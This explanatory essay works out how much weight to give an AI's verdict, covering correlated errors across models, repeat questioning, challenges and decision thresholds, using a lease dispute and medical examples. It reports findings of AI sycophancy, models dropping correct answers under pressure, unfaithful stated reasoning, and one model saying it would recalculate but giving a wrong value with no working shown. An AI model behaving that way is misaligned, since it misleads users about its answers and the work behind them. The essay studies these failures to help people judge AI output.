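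However, Lackey's examples are compatible with Goldman's ratio, because Chad is less likely to copy a wrong answer if he checks the work. Choosing a source carefully also adds less evidence when everyone already knows how reliable the source is. A friend who says "I asked the same AI, because it's right 90% of the time" gives the user no new evidence.

Barnett shows that opinions can be redundant even when nobody copies anyone else. In Barnett's example, Dawn judges the sex of chickens by their head movements, and millions of other people judge it by the chickens' strut. Both methods are 90% reliable, and nobody ever misapplies them. When Dawn says a chicken is female and everyone else says it is male, the chance that it is male is about 50%, because everyone else is using a single method that is only as reliable as Dawn's. Barnett concludes that an opinion adds nothing if you could have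 predicted it with certainty from one you had already heard. Answers from different companies' language models may be redundant in this way if the models learned similar methods from similar text.

### What ten models are worth

Statisticians have a formula for how much evidence overlapping sources provide. If n estimates are equally accurate and the errors of each pair have correlation r, their average is as precise as the average of

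n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent estimates. The reason is that averaging n independent estimates divides the variance of the error by n, while correlation multiplies the result by 1 + (n − 1)r. With r = 0, ten models count as ten, and with r = 1 they count as one. With r = 0.5 they count as 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8. Adding more models hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1/r, which here is 2.

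The formula gives the precision of an average, not how often a majority vote will be right. It also uses only the correlation between pairs of models, which doesn't determine how often all of them fail at once. Suppose three models answer the same 100 questions, each gets 10 wrong, and each pair shares two errors. All three models fail together on two questions if every pair shares the same two errors, but on none if each pair shares a different two.

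In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that all 67 models tested on a set of mathematics problems failed on the same 5.2% of them, more than twice the rate that the correlations between pairs predicted. That is only 17 problems, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%.

### How alike models' mistakes are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On a test with four options per question, pairs drawn from 71 models did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another test, usually with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Agreement on wrong answers was higher between models from the same company, by about 2 percentage points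 on the first test and 7 on the second, and a shared architecture added about 8 points on the second. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after adjusting for company and architecture.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Two accurate models will often agree because both are right, so the researchers counted only agreement beyond what two independent models with the same accuracy would show. Among 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with accuracy. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

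More recent models' errors are also strongly correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Five smaller open models were right 66% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.20. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested rough numerical estimates, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested forecasts by older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

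| Source | Number of models | Average error correlation | Equivalent number of independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 15 | 0.59 | 1.6 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

For comparison, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, so three people would typically count as about two.

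Models can be wrong fairly often even when they all agree. When all nine of Kohli's models gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened in about 1 case in 5,000. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators, who may not always be right themselves.

Faulty answer keys also make models look more alike than they are. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 questions. On seven of these, at least 36 models gave the same answer, which was wrong according to the key. In six of the seven, the key was mistaken or the question had more than one right answer.

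This problem is worse for accurate models, because a larger share of their apparent errors are mistakes in the answer key. If two models each get 5% of yes/no questions wrong, independently, and the key is wrong on 3%, their errors will appear to have a correlation of about 0.33. For two models that are right 63% of the time, the same key would produce a correlation of only about 0.01. Key errors may therefore explain some of the measured similarity among the strongest models, but that is no reason to assume they explain all of it.

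Choosing models from different companies doesn't help much. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three of Google's models. In Kohli's test, the three most similar pairs all came from different companies. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used models' internal activity to judge which claims the models treated as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activity, that share rose slightly. Similar training data is an obvious possible cause of shared errors, but Hossain and colleagues' experiment doesn't identify the cause.

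Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between strong and weak models, so mixing them adds independent evidence. Adding five weak models to six strong ones raised the equivalent number of independent models from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of a majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But three of the strong models voting alone were right 93.3% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A user who knows which model has the best record on their kind of question may therefore do better to consult that model than to take a vote.

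### A second model or a friend?

These correlations show how much the second AI's "no" is worth to the user with the lease. If two sources are wrong with probabilities p and q, and their errors have correlation r, the probability that both are wrong is

pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

If two AIs are each wrong on 10% of leases and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on about 6 leases in 100, compared with 1 if their errors were independent. If the user's errors are independent of both AIs' errors, the second AI's "no" raises the chance that the tenant must pay from 79% to 86%. The chance would be 97% if the two AIs' errors were also independent of each other.

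A friend who reads the lease independently and also says "no" would raise the probability that "no" is correct to 90%, even though the friend is right only 70% of the time. The second AI is much more accurate than the friend, but it would probably have agreed with the first AI even if the first were wrong.

If the second AI instead says "yes", the two AIs' answers cancel out, because the AIs are equally reliable and the question is yes/no. This is true however often they make the same mistake. It leaves only the user's own reading, which gives a 70% chance that the tenant may leave. The correlation between the AIs' errors makes such disagreements rarer, at about 8 leases in 100 instead of 18. Disagreements may also be more common on hard leases, where the user's own 70% would be too high.

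### Errors shared by the user and the AI

The user and the AI can also make the same errors, for example when a badly drafted clause misleads both. The table shows 100 leases, with the user right on 70% and the AI on 90% as before, for three amounts of overlap between their errors.

| | Independent errors | Some shared errors | All the AI's errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error correlation | 0 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
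| Both right | 63 | 66 | 70 |
| Only the AI right | 27 | 24 | 20 |
| Only the user right | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| AI right when they disagree | 79% | 86% | 100% |
| Both right when they agree | 95% | 92% | 87.5% |

The more errors the user and the AI share, the more the user should trust the AI when they disagree, because the user would catch fewer of the AI's mistakes. But their agreement also becomes weaker evidence that an answer is right. In the last column, answers they agree on are right only 87.5% of the time, which is worse than the AI's overall record. The user's agreement is then slight evidence against the AI's answer, because the user always agrees with the AI when it is wrong but not always when it is right.

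A user can estimate the overlap from a record of their own answers, but this takes many leases because the AI gets only about ten in every hundred wrong.

### When the AI repeats or rejects the human consensus

An AI trained on human writing has usually read what the experts think. If you know that nearly every handbook says a tenant must give notice in writing, you can predict that the AI will say so too, and by Barnett's account its agreement adds almost nothing. Its agreement would add more if the AI had reached the answer another way, such as by reading the court rulings itself.

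An AI's disagreement with the expert consensus is more informative than its agreement because it is harder to predict. Suppose the consensus is right on 970 of 1,000 yes/no questions. The AI wrongly rejects it on 2% of those, or about 19, and correctly rejects it on 6 of the 30 where the experts are wrong. When the AI agrees with the consensus, the chance that the consensus is right rises only from 97% to 97.5%. When the AI rejects it, the chance falls to 76%. The AI is still probably wrong when it disagrees, but it is right about one time in four.

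The best way to tell discoveries from errors is to look for a specific, checkable mistake in the consensus. The physicists who re-examined GPT-6 Astra's answers could find the mistakes in their own solutions once they knew where to look. Suppose the AI identifies a mistake that survives checking in 80% of the cases where it is right to depart from the consensus, and in 10% of the cases where it is wrong. A departure then has a 71% chance of being right if the AI identifies such a mistake, and about a 6% chance if it doesn't.

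It also matters whether the AI has evidence that the experts lacked when they formed their view. If a court changed the rule on notice last month, the handbooks are out of date, and the user can look up the ruling. The consensus may also be weaker than it looks if forty handbooks are all copied from one textbook, as in Goldman's guru example. The AI's overall accuracy is a poor guide here because it comes mostly from questions on which the AI and the experts agree. A record of how often the AI was right when it disagreed with experts would be much more useful.

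Agreement from other models is weaker evidence, since they may share a misconception. Nearly all 37 models contradicted the answer key on seven questions, which suggests that near-unanimity can sometimes reveal a human error. But all 37 were marked wrong on 160 questions, and the key was right on most of them.

### When two reliable sources disagree

Sometimes a user has no opinion of their own and must choose between two sources they trust. Suppose Al and Bert are good weather forecasters. Gallow proves in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters* that one plan for using their forecasts, though it seems reasonable, is inconsistent unless you are certain that the two forecasts will be the same. The plan is to adopt Al's probability of rain if you hear only Al's forecast, Bert's if you hear only Bert's, and a weighted average if you hear both.

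Suppose Al says 2/3, so you adopt 2/3, and you plan to average Al's forecast with Bert's once you hear Bert's. Your credence now must equal the average of the credences you might end up with, weighted by how likely each one is. It can equal 2/3 only if you expect Bert's forecast to be 2/3 on average. Suppose you also know that both forecasters always say either 1/3 or 2/3. Then Bert's forecast can average 2/3 only if Bert is certain to say 2/3. The same argument applies when Al says 1/3, so you must be certain that the two will never differ.

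The general proof extends this to any forecasts. Write A and B for the two forecasts and E for an expected value. If you expect Bert to match Al on average whatever Al says, then E[AB] = E[A²]. If you also expect Al to match Bert on average, then E[AB] = E[B²]. It follows that

E[(A − B)²] = E[A²] − 2E[AB] + E[B²] = 0

A squared difference is never negative, so its average can be zero only if the forecasts are certain to be equal. DeGroot and Mortera had found a closely related result, that an average of experts' probabilities can't give every expert a positive weight.

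Gallow suggests two solutions. You could keep averaging but stop treating either forecaster alone as an expert. For example, if you heard only that Al said 1/3, you might move to 5/12, because Bert might say 2/3. Or you could rank them, so that Al's forecast always overrides Bert's.

A third option is the multiplying rule that Easwaran and colleagues propose. Suppose Al and Bert have independent evidence and rain is initially 50% likely. If you hear only one forecast, you can adopt it. If both say 2/3, you should move to 80%, and if one says 1/3 and the other 2/3, you should return to 50%. Gallow finds any answer but 2/3 implausible when both say 2/3. That is reasonable if forecasters discuss their forecasts before publishing them, as Al and Bert do in his example, but not if they have separate evidence.

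Two language models are usually somewhere between these cases, and the overlap in their errors can change which answer the user should accept. In an earlier example, the user and a friend with an 85% record said "yes", the AI said "no", and "yes" was 59% likely. Suppose the friend is replaced by a second AI with the same 85% record, whose errors have a correlation of about 0.5 with the first AI's. Both AIs are then wrong on about 7 leases in 100, only the first is wrong on 3, and only the second is wrong on 8. When they disagree, the first is right 73% of the time, compared with 61% if their errors were independent. If the user and the second AI say "yes" and the first AI says "no", "yes" is only 47% likely, so the user should accept "no".

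## What can one learn by questioning the AI?

The user with the lease can ask the AI that said "no" more questions instead of looking for another opinion. As with a second opinion, the reply is informative only if an AI that is right tends to reply differently from one that is wrong.

Before any follow-up, the AI is right in 27 of the 34 disputes, or 79%. Suppose the user replies "I think that's wrong", and the AI keeps its answer in 90% of the disputes where it is right and 60% of those where it is wrong. On average, it keeps 24.3 right answers and 4.2 wrong ones, so an answer it keeps has an 85% chance of being right. It abandons 2.7 right answers and 2.8 wrong ones, so an answer it abandons has a 49% chance of being right. Another AI with the same record might abandon 50% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. An answer that AI abandons still has a 76% chance of being right, so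 a user who takes the concession as proof that they were right will be mistaken about three times out of four.

Even with the first AI, the challenge hardly affects which answer the user should accept. A user who sticks with the AI's original verdict is right in 27 of the 34 disputes, and one who accepts whatever the AI says after the challenge is right in 27.1. But the challenge does change how sure the user should be, which may determine whether a lawyer is worth the fee.

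### Asking again in a new session

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) proposed using this variation by having the model reason through a problem several times and taking the most common final answer. On some sets of problems this raised the accuracy of larger models by 12 to 18 percentage points. Researchers also began to treat agreement among the answers as a sign that the model was right.

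Counting identical answers is easy with yes/no questions, but two sentences can differ and still mean the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues dealt with this in 2024 by measuring semantic entropy, a method that *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) describes. It sorts the answers into groups by meaning and measures how evenly they spread across the groups. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, the entropy is

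H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

With natural logarithms, ten answers that all mean the same give 0, an 8–2 split gives 0.50 and a 5–5 split gives 0.69.

A user can learn more by repeating the question in a new session, because a model that can see its earlier answer tends to stick to it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B two-choice questions about the latitudes of cities, then asked for a final answer to each. When the model could see its first answer and received no advice, it never changed its answer. Its confidence also rose about 21 points above the justified level, although it had learned nothing new. When the first answer was hidden, the model sometimes chose differently and its confidence stayed accurate. A new session hides the first answer unless the chatbot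 remembers earlier conversations.

However, asking again can't reveal a mistake that the AI makes every time. Suppose that the AI would repeat 24 of its 27 correct verdicts and 4 of its 7 wrong ones in every session, and would repeat the remaining 3 of each kind half the time. If it says "no" again in one new session, the chance that "no" is right rises from 79% to 82%. If it says "no" in five new sessions, the chance rises to 85%, and no number of repeats can raise it above 86%. If the AI says "yes" in any of the sessions, the chance falls to 50%.

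Such fixed mistakes are common. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 extra answers per question in *Too Consistent to Detect* and counted the errors that recurred in all of them. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between answers, but about as many recurring ones. They also tested whether semantic entropy could pick out the wrong answer from a random pair of one right and one wrong. It did so 82% to 92% of the time when the error varied, but only 36% to 54% of the time when it recurred, which is about chance or worse.

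High agreement can therefore be weak evidence that an answer is right. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed sets of 50 answers to graduate-level science questions. On most questions, GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and that answer was wrong on 48% of these questions. Its most common answer was wrong on 52% of all the questions, so an answer with strong agreement was only slightly more likely to be right.

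Newer models usually write out their reasoning before answering, which makes them more accurate but may make their remaining mistakes harder to find by asking the same question repeatedly. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models on five sets of questions, with written reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. For the smaller model on one set of maths problems, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%.

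### Rewording the question

A mistake that recurs in every session may still depend on how the user phrased the question. If the user asked "May the tenant leave early without paying?", they can open another session and ask "Would a tenant who left early have to pay?" An AI with a settled view will answer yes to one question and no to the other. If it answers no to both, the wording produced at least one of the answers.

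In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) used reversed questions like these to measure how much ten commercial models lean towards "yes" or "no" whatever the question means. On moral questions, the lean was at most 6.6 percentage points without pressure from a user. Once a user disputed the answer, the lean often shifted towards "no". On arithmetic questions, a fairly confident opposing opinion shifted the lean by an average of 13.5 points. A "no" that comes after an argument is therefore weaker evidence than one given at the start, and is worth testing with the reversed question.

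When a question has several options, the user can also change their order. Althoubi reports that when Ding did this, the accuracy of the most common answer fell from 50% to 29%, so some of the apparent agreement had come from an option's position in the list.

To turn the result of such a test into a probability, the user needs to know how often rewording the question changes a right answer to a wrong one, and how often it changes a wrong answer to a right one. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) defines measures of both. A single rate of changed answers would not distinguish between them.

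### Saying the answer is wrong

Early experiments gave chatbots a reputation for changing their answers when challenged. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports that in a 2023 study by Laban and colleagues, ten models changed 46% of their classifications in response to questions such as "Are you sure?" Researchers call this tendency to side with the user over the truth "sycophancy".

Later work also counted the changes that improved the answer. *PARROT* (2025) summarises a study in which models changed more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong. These counts alone don't show that the answers a model changed were more likely to have been wrong than the ones it kept. If a model gets 60 of 100 yes/no questions wrong and changes half of its answers at random, about 30 changes will correct an error and about 20 will introduce one, even though right and wrong answers were equally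 likely to be changed.

*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) measured the two rates separately. Four small open models answered multiple-choice questions, and the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The table applies some of the results to the lease dispute, as if they came from yes/no questions. Short replies were limited to 96 tokens (words or pieces of words) and long ones to 1,024.

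| Model, questions and reply | Abandons a right answer | Corrects a wrong answer | 79% becomes, if it gives way | 79% becomes, if it stands firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mixed exam subjects, short | 8.4% | 12.3% | 72% | 80% |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed exam subjects, long | 13.6% | 43.2% | 55% | 85% |
| Qwen3-4B, school science, long | 3.6% | 49.6% | 22% | 88% |
| OLMo-2 7B, mixed exam subjects, long | 19.7% | 33.7% | 69% | 82% |

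If the model has to keep its reply short, it can't work through the problem again, so the reply is nearly worthless as a test. A user who adds "just answer yes or no" to a challenge therefore loses most of the information a longer reply could give.

Lee also derives a rule for when a challenge improves accuracy. If c is the share of wrong answers the model corrects and k is the share of right answers it abandons, the challenge helps when the model's initial accuracy is below

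c / (c + k)

In a yes/no dispute, the user can apply the same threshold to decide whether to go back to their own answer when the AI backs down. For Qwen3-4B on the mixed subjects, the threshold is 76%, slightly below the user's 79%, so the AI's original "no" would still be more likely to be right. On school science it is 93%, so a user who started at 79% should go back to their own answer.

A model can apologize without changing its answer. OLMo-2 opened 80% of its long replies with phrases such as "You're right", but abandoned only a fifth of its correct answers. The user has to read to the end to see which answer the model finally gives.

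Commercial models also vary greatly in how they respond to being challenged. Huang and Zhang had models track two changing numbers through many rounds of arithmetic, then disputed the results. Under a mild challenge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 65 percentage points more often than right ones. When the user expressed a fairly confident opposing opinion, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers about 16 points more often than wrong ones. If the AI did the same with leases, giving way in 80% of cases when it was right and 64% when it was wrong, giving way would *raise* the user's confidence in the AI's original verdict from 79% to 83%.

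Under most of the polite challenges, Sonnet also wrote out new calculations in 70% to 91% of its replies, compared with 15% when nobody challenged it. Of the replies with new calculations, 85% or more reached the correct answer. Haiku mostly changed its answer without showing any work. So a changed answer deserves more weight when the AI gives a new reading of the clause than when it simply agrees.

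The wording of a challenge also matters, and a model that resists one kind may yield to another. On moral questions, stating the opposite opinion moved GPT-5 mini's answers by 38 percentage points, while a mild challenge that named no alternative moved them by 5. The same challenges moved Haiku's answers by 13 and 22 points, respectively. A user who measures how often an AI changes its answer after "Are you sure?" can't assume the same rate after "I think the tenant may leave".

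A good record at solving problems doesn't show how a model will respond to pressure, either. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad et al., 2026) gave 13 models a student's correct solution to an engineering problem. The student insisted that the solution was wrong and that friends, the professor and the answer key all disagreed with it. On problems the models had solved themselves, Gemini 4 Argon rejected the correct solution 1.6% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 25.5% and GLM-5.3-Flash 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.5% of the problems but confirmed only 78% of the correct solutions. The study didn't test how often models reject correct work when the student asks about it neutrally, so pressure may not explain all of the rejections.

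Models can also overreact to an opposing answer that deserves no weight. When Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma 3 12B that another model disagreed with it, and how accurate that model was, Gemma's confidence moved about 2.6 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule. Its response to agreement was almost correct. Gemma usually switched answers unless its initial confidence had been above 77%, even when told that the other model was right only half the time, which is no better than guessing on a two-option question. In this part of the experiment, Gemma could not see its own first answer.

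Training a model never to change its answer when questioned wouldn't help the user. When Lee altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity to make it keep its answers, the model stopped abandoning correct answers, but it also corrected only 1.5% of its wrong ones, down from 13.8%. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns of the same side effect. If an AI almost always keeps its answer, the user can't tell its mistakes from its correct answers by questioning it.

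### Supplying evidence

If the AI changes its verdict after the user gives it the side letter, the obvious explanation is that it now has a relevant fact it lacked. The explanation is less clear when the user gives it only an argument about the same twelve pages, because a mistaken argument can still persuade. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) compared three ways of suggesting a wrong answer to a model. Two reduced performance by 11% and 7%. The third, which added a plausible but mistaken justification taken from a strong model's own wrong answer, reduced it by 34%.

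Telling an AI an answer also has a strong effect on what it says. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) studied small open models on short factual questions and collected 81 errors that one of the models repeated when asked again. Starting a new chat corrected none of them. Telling the model the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the phrasing. But telling a model a plausible wrong answer often made it abandon a right one. So an AI adopting the user's answer right after hearing it is poor evidence that the answer is correct.

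Tran also tried giving the models one sentence retrieved from a document. Sentences that contained the answer corrected 67% to 76% of the persistent errors, while those that didn't corrected at most about 16%. In some cases, a sentence without the answer made the model drop up to 70% of its right answers. Irrelevant material can therefore change a verdict. The user can check whether this is happening by opening another session and supplying a harmless letter, say about repainting the front door. If the AI changes its verdict as readily after that letter as after the side letter, neither change means much.

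The user can also show the AI their own reasoning and ask whether it contains a mistake. Apostolakis and colleagues tried this with student work containing a planted error, and asked only "Is my work correct?" Every model found the error and named the right step in at least 90% of cases. The solutions were neatly typed and each had a single clear mistake, so real reasoning would probably be harder to check.

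For the user with the lease, the more serious problem is that the AI has already disagreed. If it misread clause 14 the first time, it will probably find fault with a correct reading. Suppose it reports a mistake in 95% of the user's wrong readings and 70% of their right ones. Reporting a mistake then raises the chance that its first verdict was right only from 79% to 84%. If it flagged just 10% of the right readings, the chance would rise to 97%. At the 70% rate, reporting no mistake lowers the chance to 39%, because the AI would be backing away from its earlier view.

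### Asking for reasons

An AI will nearly always give reasons when asked, but those reasons may not be what produced the answer. In a 2023 experiment, Turpin and colleagues showed models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, and explained the choice with arguments that didn't mention the pattern. Researchers call stated reasoning faithful if it reflects what actually led to the answer. It is hard to measure how often AI reasoning is faithful, partly because, as *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) argues, different ways of scoring give different results.

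In a recent example from Huang and Zhang, Haiku 4.5 had correctly worked through 54 rounds of arithmetic when the user disagreed fairly confidently. Haiku wrote that it would recalculate, then gave a new, wrong value without showing any calculation. Saying it would recalculate would have reassured anyone who didn't look for the calculation.

An unfaithful reason can still be a good one. If the AI answers "no" because of a habit picked up in training and then quotes a clause that does impose the penalty, the user learns something about the lease but little about how the AI reached its verdict, and so little about whether it will be right next time.

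Explanations don't reliably help people tell right verdicts from wrong ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found, in an experiment with 308 people, that explanations made participants rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Participants relied less on incorrect answers when the AI supplied sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. A fluent explanation, like a confident tone, is weak evidence that the AI is right, even when nobody designed it to deceive. Suppose a user finds the explanation convincing in 90% of cases where the AI is right and 80% of cases where it is wrong. A convincing explanation then raises the probability that the AI is right only from 79% to 81%.

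### Reasons one can check

Users can check some of an AI's reasons without relying on the AI. If an AI says that 8,633 isn't a prime number because it equals 89 × 97, anybody can multiply the two numbers, which is faster than finding them. The user then no longer needs the AI's record to judge whether 8,633 is prime.

Machine-checked proofs extend this to long mathematical arguments. The AI writes the proof in a formal language, and a separate program, such as the proof assistant Lean, checks that every step follows by fixed rules. The rules are the same whoever wrote the proof, so the program would reject a persuasive argument with a gap. A reader must still check that the formal statement matches their question and that the proof doesn't assume that statement as an extra axiom. These checks are usually far less work than following the proof, but they require someone who understands both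 the question and the formal language.

The user can only partly check the AI's reasons about a lease. They can confirm that clause 14 exists and that the AI has quoted it accurately, or look up a court ruling it cites. Suppose such a check succeeds in 95% of the cases where the AI is right and 40% of those where it is wrong. Success then raises the probability that the AI is right from 79% to 90%, and failure lowers it to 24%. This check is therefore much more useful than hearing the AI repeat its verdict or apologise for it.

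But deciding whether clause 14 settles the dispute requires interpreting the lease, which the user gets right only 70% of the time. If the user rejects the AI's reason because they read the clause differently, they have restated the disagreement without checking anything. If the AI says that "courts usually take the landlord's side here" but names no case, the user can only choose whether to trust it, much as with the original "no".

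### An order of questioning

The 79% figure assumes that the AI gave its verdict without knowing the user's answer. Once the user has said "I'm sure the tenant may leave", the AI's record on neutral questions no longer applies. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of effect on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using 40 debatable questions and versions of them rewritten as statements. Replies to the questions showed almost no sycophancy, while replies to the statements scored 24 percentage points higher for it. Sycophancy rose further when the user sounded more certain or wrote "I believe". Having the model turn a statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. The topics had no clear right answers, so the study measured flattery and agreement, not accuracy.

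Claiming expertise does not keep an AI from echoing your opinion. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites research in which a user's opinion could override a model's knowledge, regardless of the expertise the user claimed. A lawyer who states a view first may therefore hear it repeated, just as a tenant would.

This suggests leaving the user's own answer until last:

1. Write down your own answer and reasons, without showing them to the AI.
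2. Give the AI all the documents, including the side letter, and ask a neutral question.
3. Ask again in a new session, and in another with the question reversed.
4. Ask which passages the verdict depends on and what the best case for the opposite answer is. Check the quotations and any rulings.
5. Raise anything it seems to have missed as a question. "Does clause 14 affect this?" gives away less than "Clause 14 lets the tenant leave."
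6. In a separate session, submit your reasoning without saying whose it is or whether you agree with it, and ask if it contains a mistake.
7. Only then say that you disagree. Leave room for a long reply, and look for new work on the lease.

An AI's replies to repeated questioning are not independent pieces of evidence. Huang and Zhang found that an opposing opinion moved answers about 40 percentage points more on questions where a model's repeated answers had already varied, so asking again and pushing back partly detect the same uncertainty. The evidence from repeated challenges overlaps even more. If three firm replies were independent, they would raise the user's confidence from 79% to 93%. But if an AI that withstands the first challenge always withstands the next two, the first reply raises confidence to 85% and the others add nothing.

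## Can one believe the AI and still act against it?

After questioning the AI, the user has a credence but still has to decide what to do. The most probable answer isn't always the right one to act on, because some mistakes are worse than others.

Suppose an AI says that a lump in a patient's breast is benign. Her doctor considers this along with everything else she knows, and puts the chance that the AI is right at 95%. The doctor can order a biopsy, in which a tissue sample is taken for testing, or leave the lump alone. Suppose also that missing a cancer does 100 units of harm and a biopsy does 2. The expected loss of each option is the sum of the harm in each possible case, weighted by the probability of that case.

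| | Benign (95%) | Cancer (5%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wait | 0 | 100 | 5 |

The doctor should order the biopsy even though she believes the AI. If she does this for 100 such patients, she will test 95 harmless lumps, but the total loss from the biopsies will be 200 units, compared with 500 if she left every lump alone.

If the chance of cancer is p, waiting has an expected loss of 100p, so the biopsy is better whenever p is above 2%. In general, a precaution that causes a loss of c and prevents a loss of L is worth taking when the probability of the loss it prevents is above c / L. The AI's verdict can change the doctor's decision only by moving her estimate across this threshold. If she put the chance of cancer at 20% before hearing the verdict, the verdict has changed her opinion a great deal, but she should order the biopsy either way. To bring her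 below 2%, the AI would have to be more than 12 times as likely to say "benign" when a lump is benign as when it is cancer.

A small difference in credence can also change what someone should do if it crosses a threshold. Suppose the user with the lease is the tenant. Leaving early will cost £2,000 if there is a penalty and nothing if there isn't, while staying will cost £1,700 in rent for a flat the tenant no longer needs. Staying is better only if the chance of a penalty is above 85%. On the total evidence view, the tenant weighs their own reading together with the AI's verdict, arrives at 79%, and should leave, although the AI is probably right about the penalty. The tenant should stay on the preemption view, because the verdict replaces their own reading and puts the chance at 90%.

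### Following an AI that is probably wrong

Following an AI's advice can also make sense when you think it is probably wrong. Suppose an AI suggests that a patient's mild rash comes from a new washing powder, and the doctor thinks this is only 20% likely. Changing the powder for two weeks is 1 unit of trouble and would prevent 20 units of itching if the AI is right, so the expected benefit is 4 units, which outweighs the trouble. If the rash stays, the patient can start using the powder again, and the doctor has evidence that it wasn't the cause.

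The doctor would need much more confidence in the AI if it suggested a drug that sometimes causes permanent deafness. She should also consider the harm of delay. Two weeks spent on washing powder matter little if the rash is harmless, but a lot if it is the first sign of a serious infection.

### Paying for more evidence

The doctor with the lump may have a third option. Suppose she can repeat the scan in six weeks, which adds 0.2 units of loss, and order a biopsy only if the lump has grown. The scan shows growth in 90% of cancers and 10% of benign lumps, and finding a cancer six weeks late does 5 units of extra harm. The expected loss is then about 1.2 units, compared with 2 for an immediate biopsy. An immediate biopsy is better if finding a cancer six weeks late does more than about 23 units of extra harm.

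The second scan is useful because its result can change what the doctor does. If the lump hasn't grown, the chance of cancer falls to about 0.6%, and she can leave it alone. A test doesn't help her decide if she would do the same thing whatever the result, even if she learns a lot about the lump from it.

The same reasoning shows how much a lawyer's opinion is worth. A tenant who is 79% sure of the penalty does best to leave, with an expected loss of £1,580. With advice from a lawyer who was never wrong, the tenant would stay if there is a penalty and leave if there isn't, which lowers the expected loss to about £1,340. The opinion is worth at most about £240, or about £210 if the lawyer is right 95% of the time and makes errors independently of the tenant and the AI. If the tenant were already 99% sure of the penalty, even a perfect lawyer's opinion would be worth only £17.

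### Deferring, overruling or asking another doctor

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) discusses three rules that medical ethicists have proposed for clinicians who disagree with an AI: defer to the AI, overrule it, or ask a second human. The paper applies each rule to an invented case, a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding in the gut. An AI that performs about as well as human clinicians recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The doctor, Parker, would rather monitor the patient closely without giving any drug.

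Bjerring and Busch argue that doctors, as seekers of truth, have a duty to adopt the verdict of a superior AI, although they worry that this conflicts with patient-centred medicine. Pozzi and colleagues object that researchers often exaggerate how accurate medical AI is, and that accuracy is only one consideration in choosing a treatment. The first objection has become weaker as AI has improved. MAI-DxO, for example, did much better than generalists on difficult diagnoses. The second objection is stronger, because Parker can see that the patient is stable and knows that the patient fears blood thinners after a bad experience, and an AI's record of correct diagnoses doesn't show how much those facts should count.

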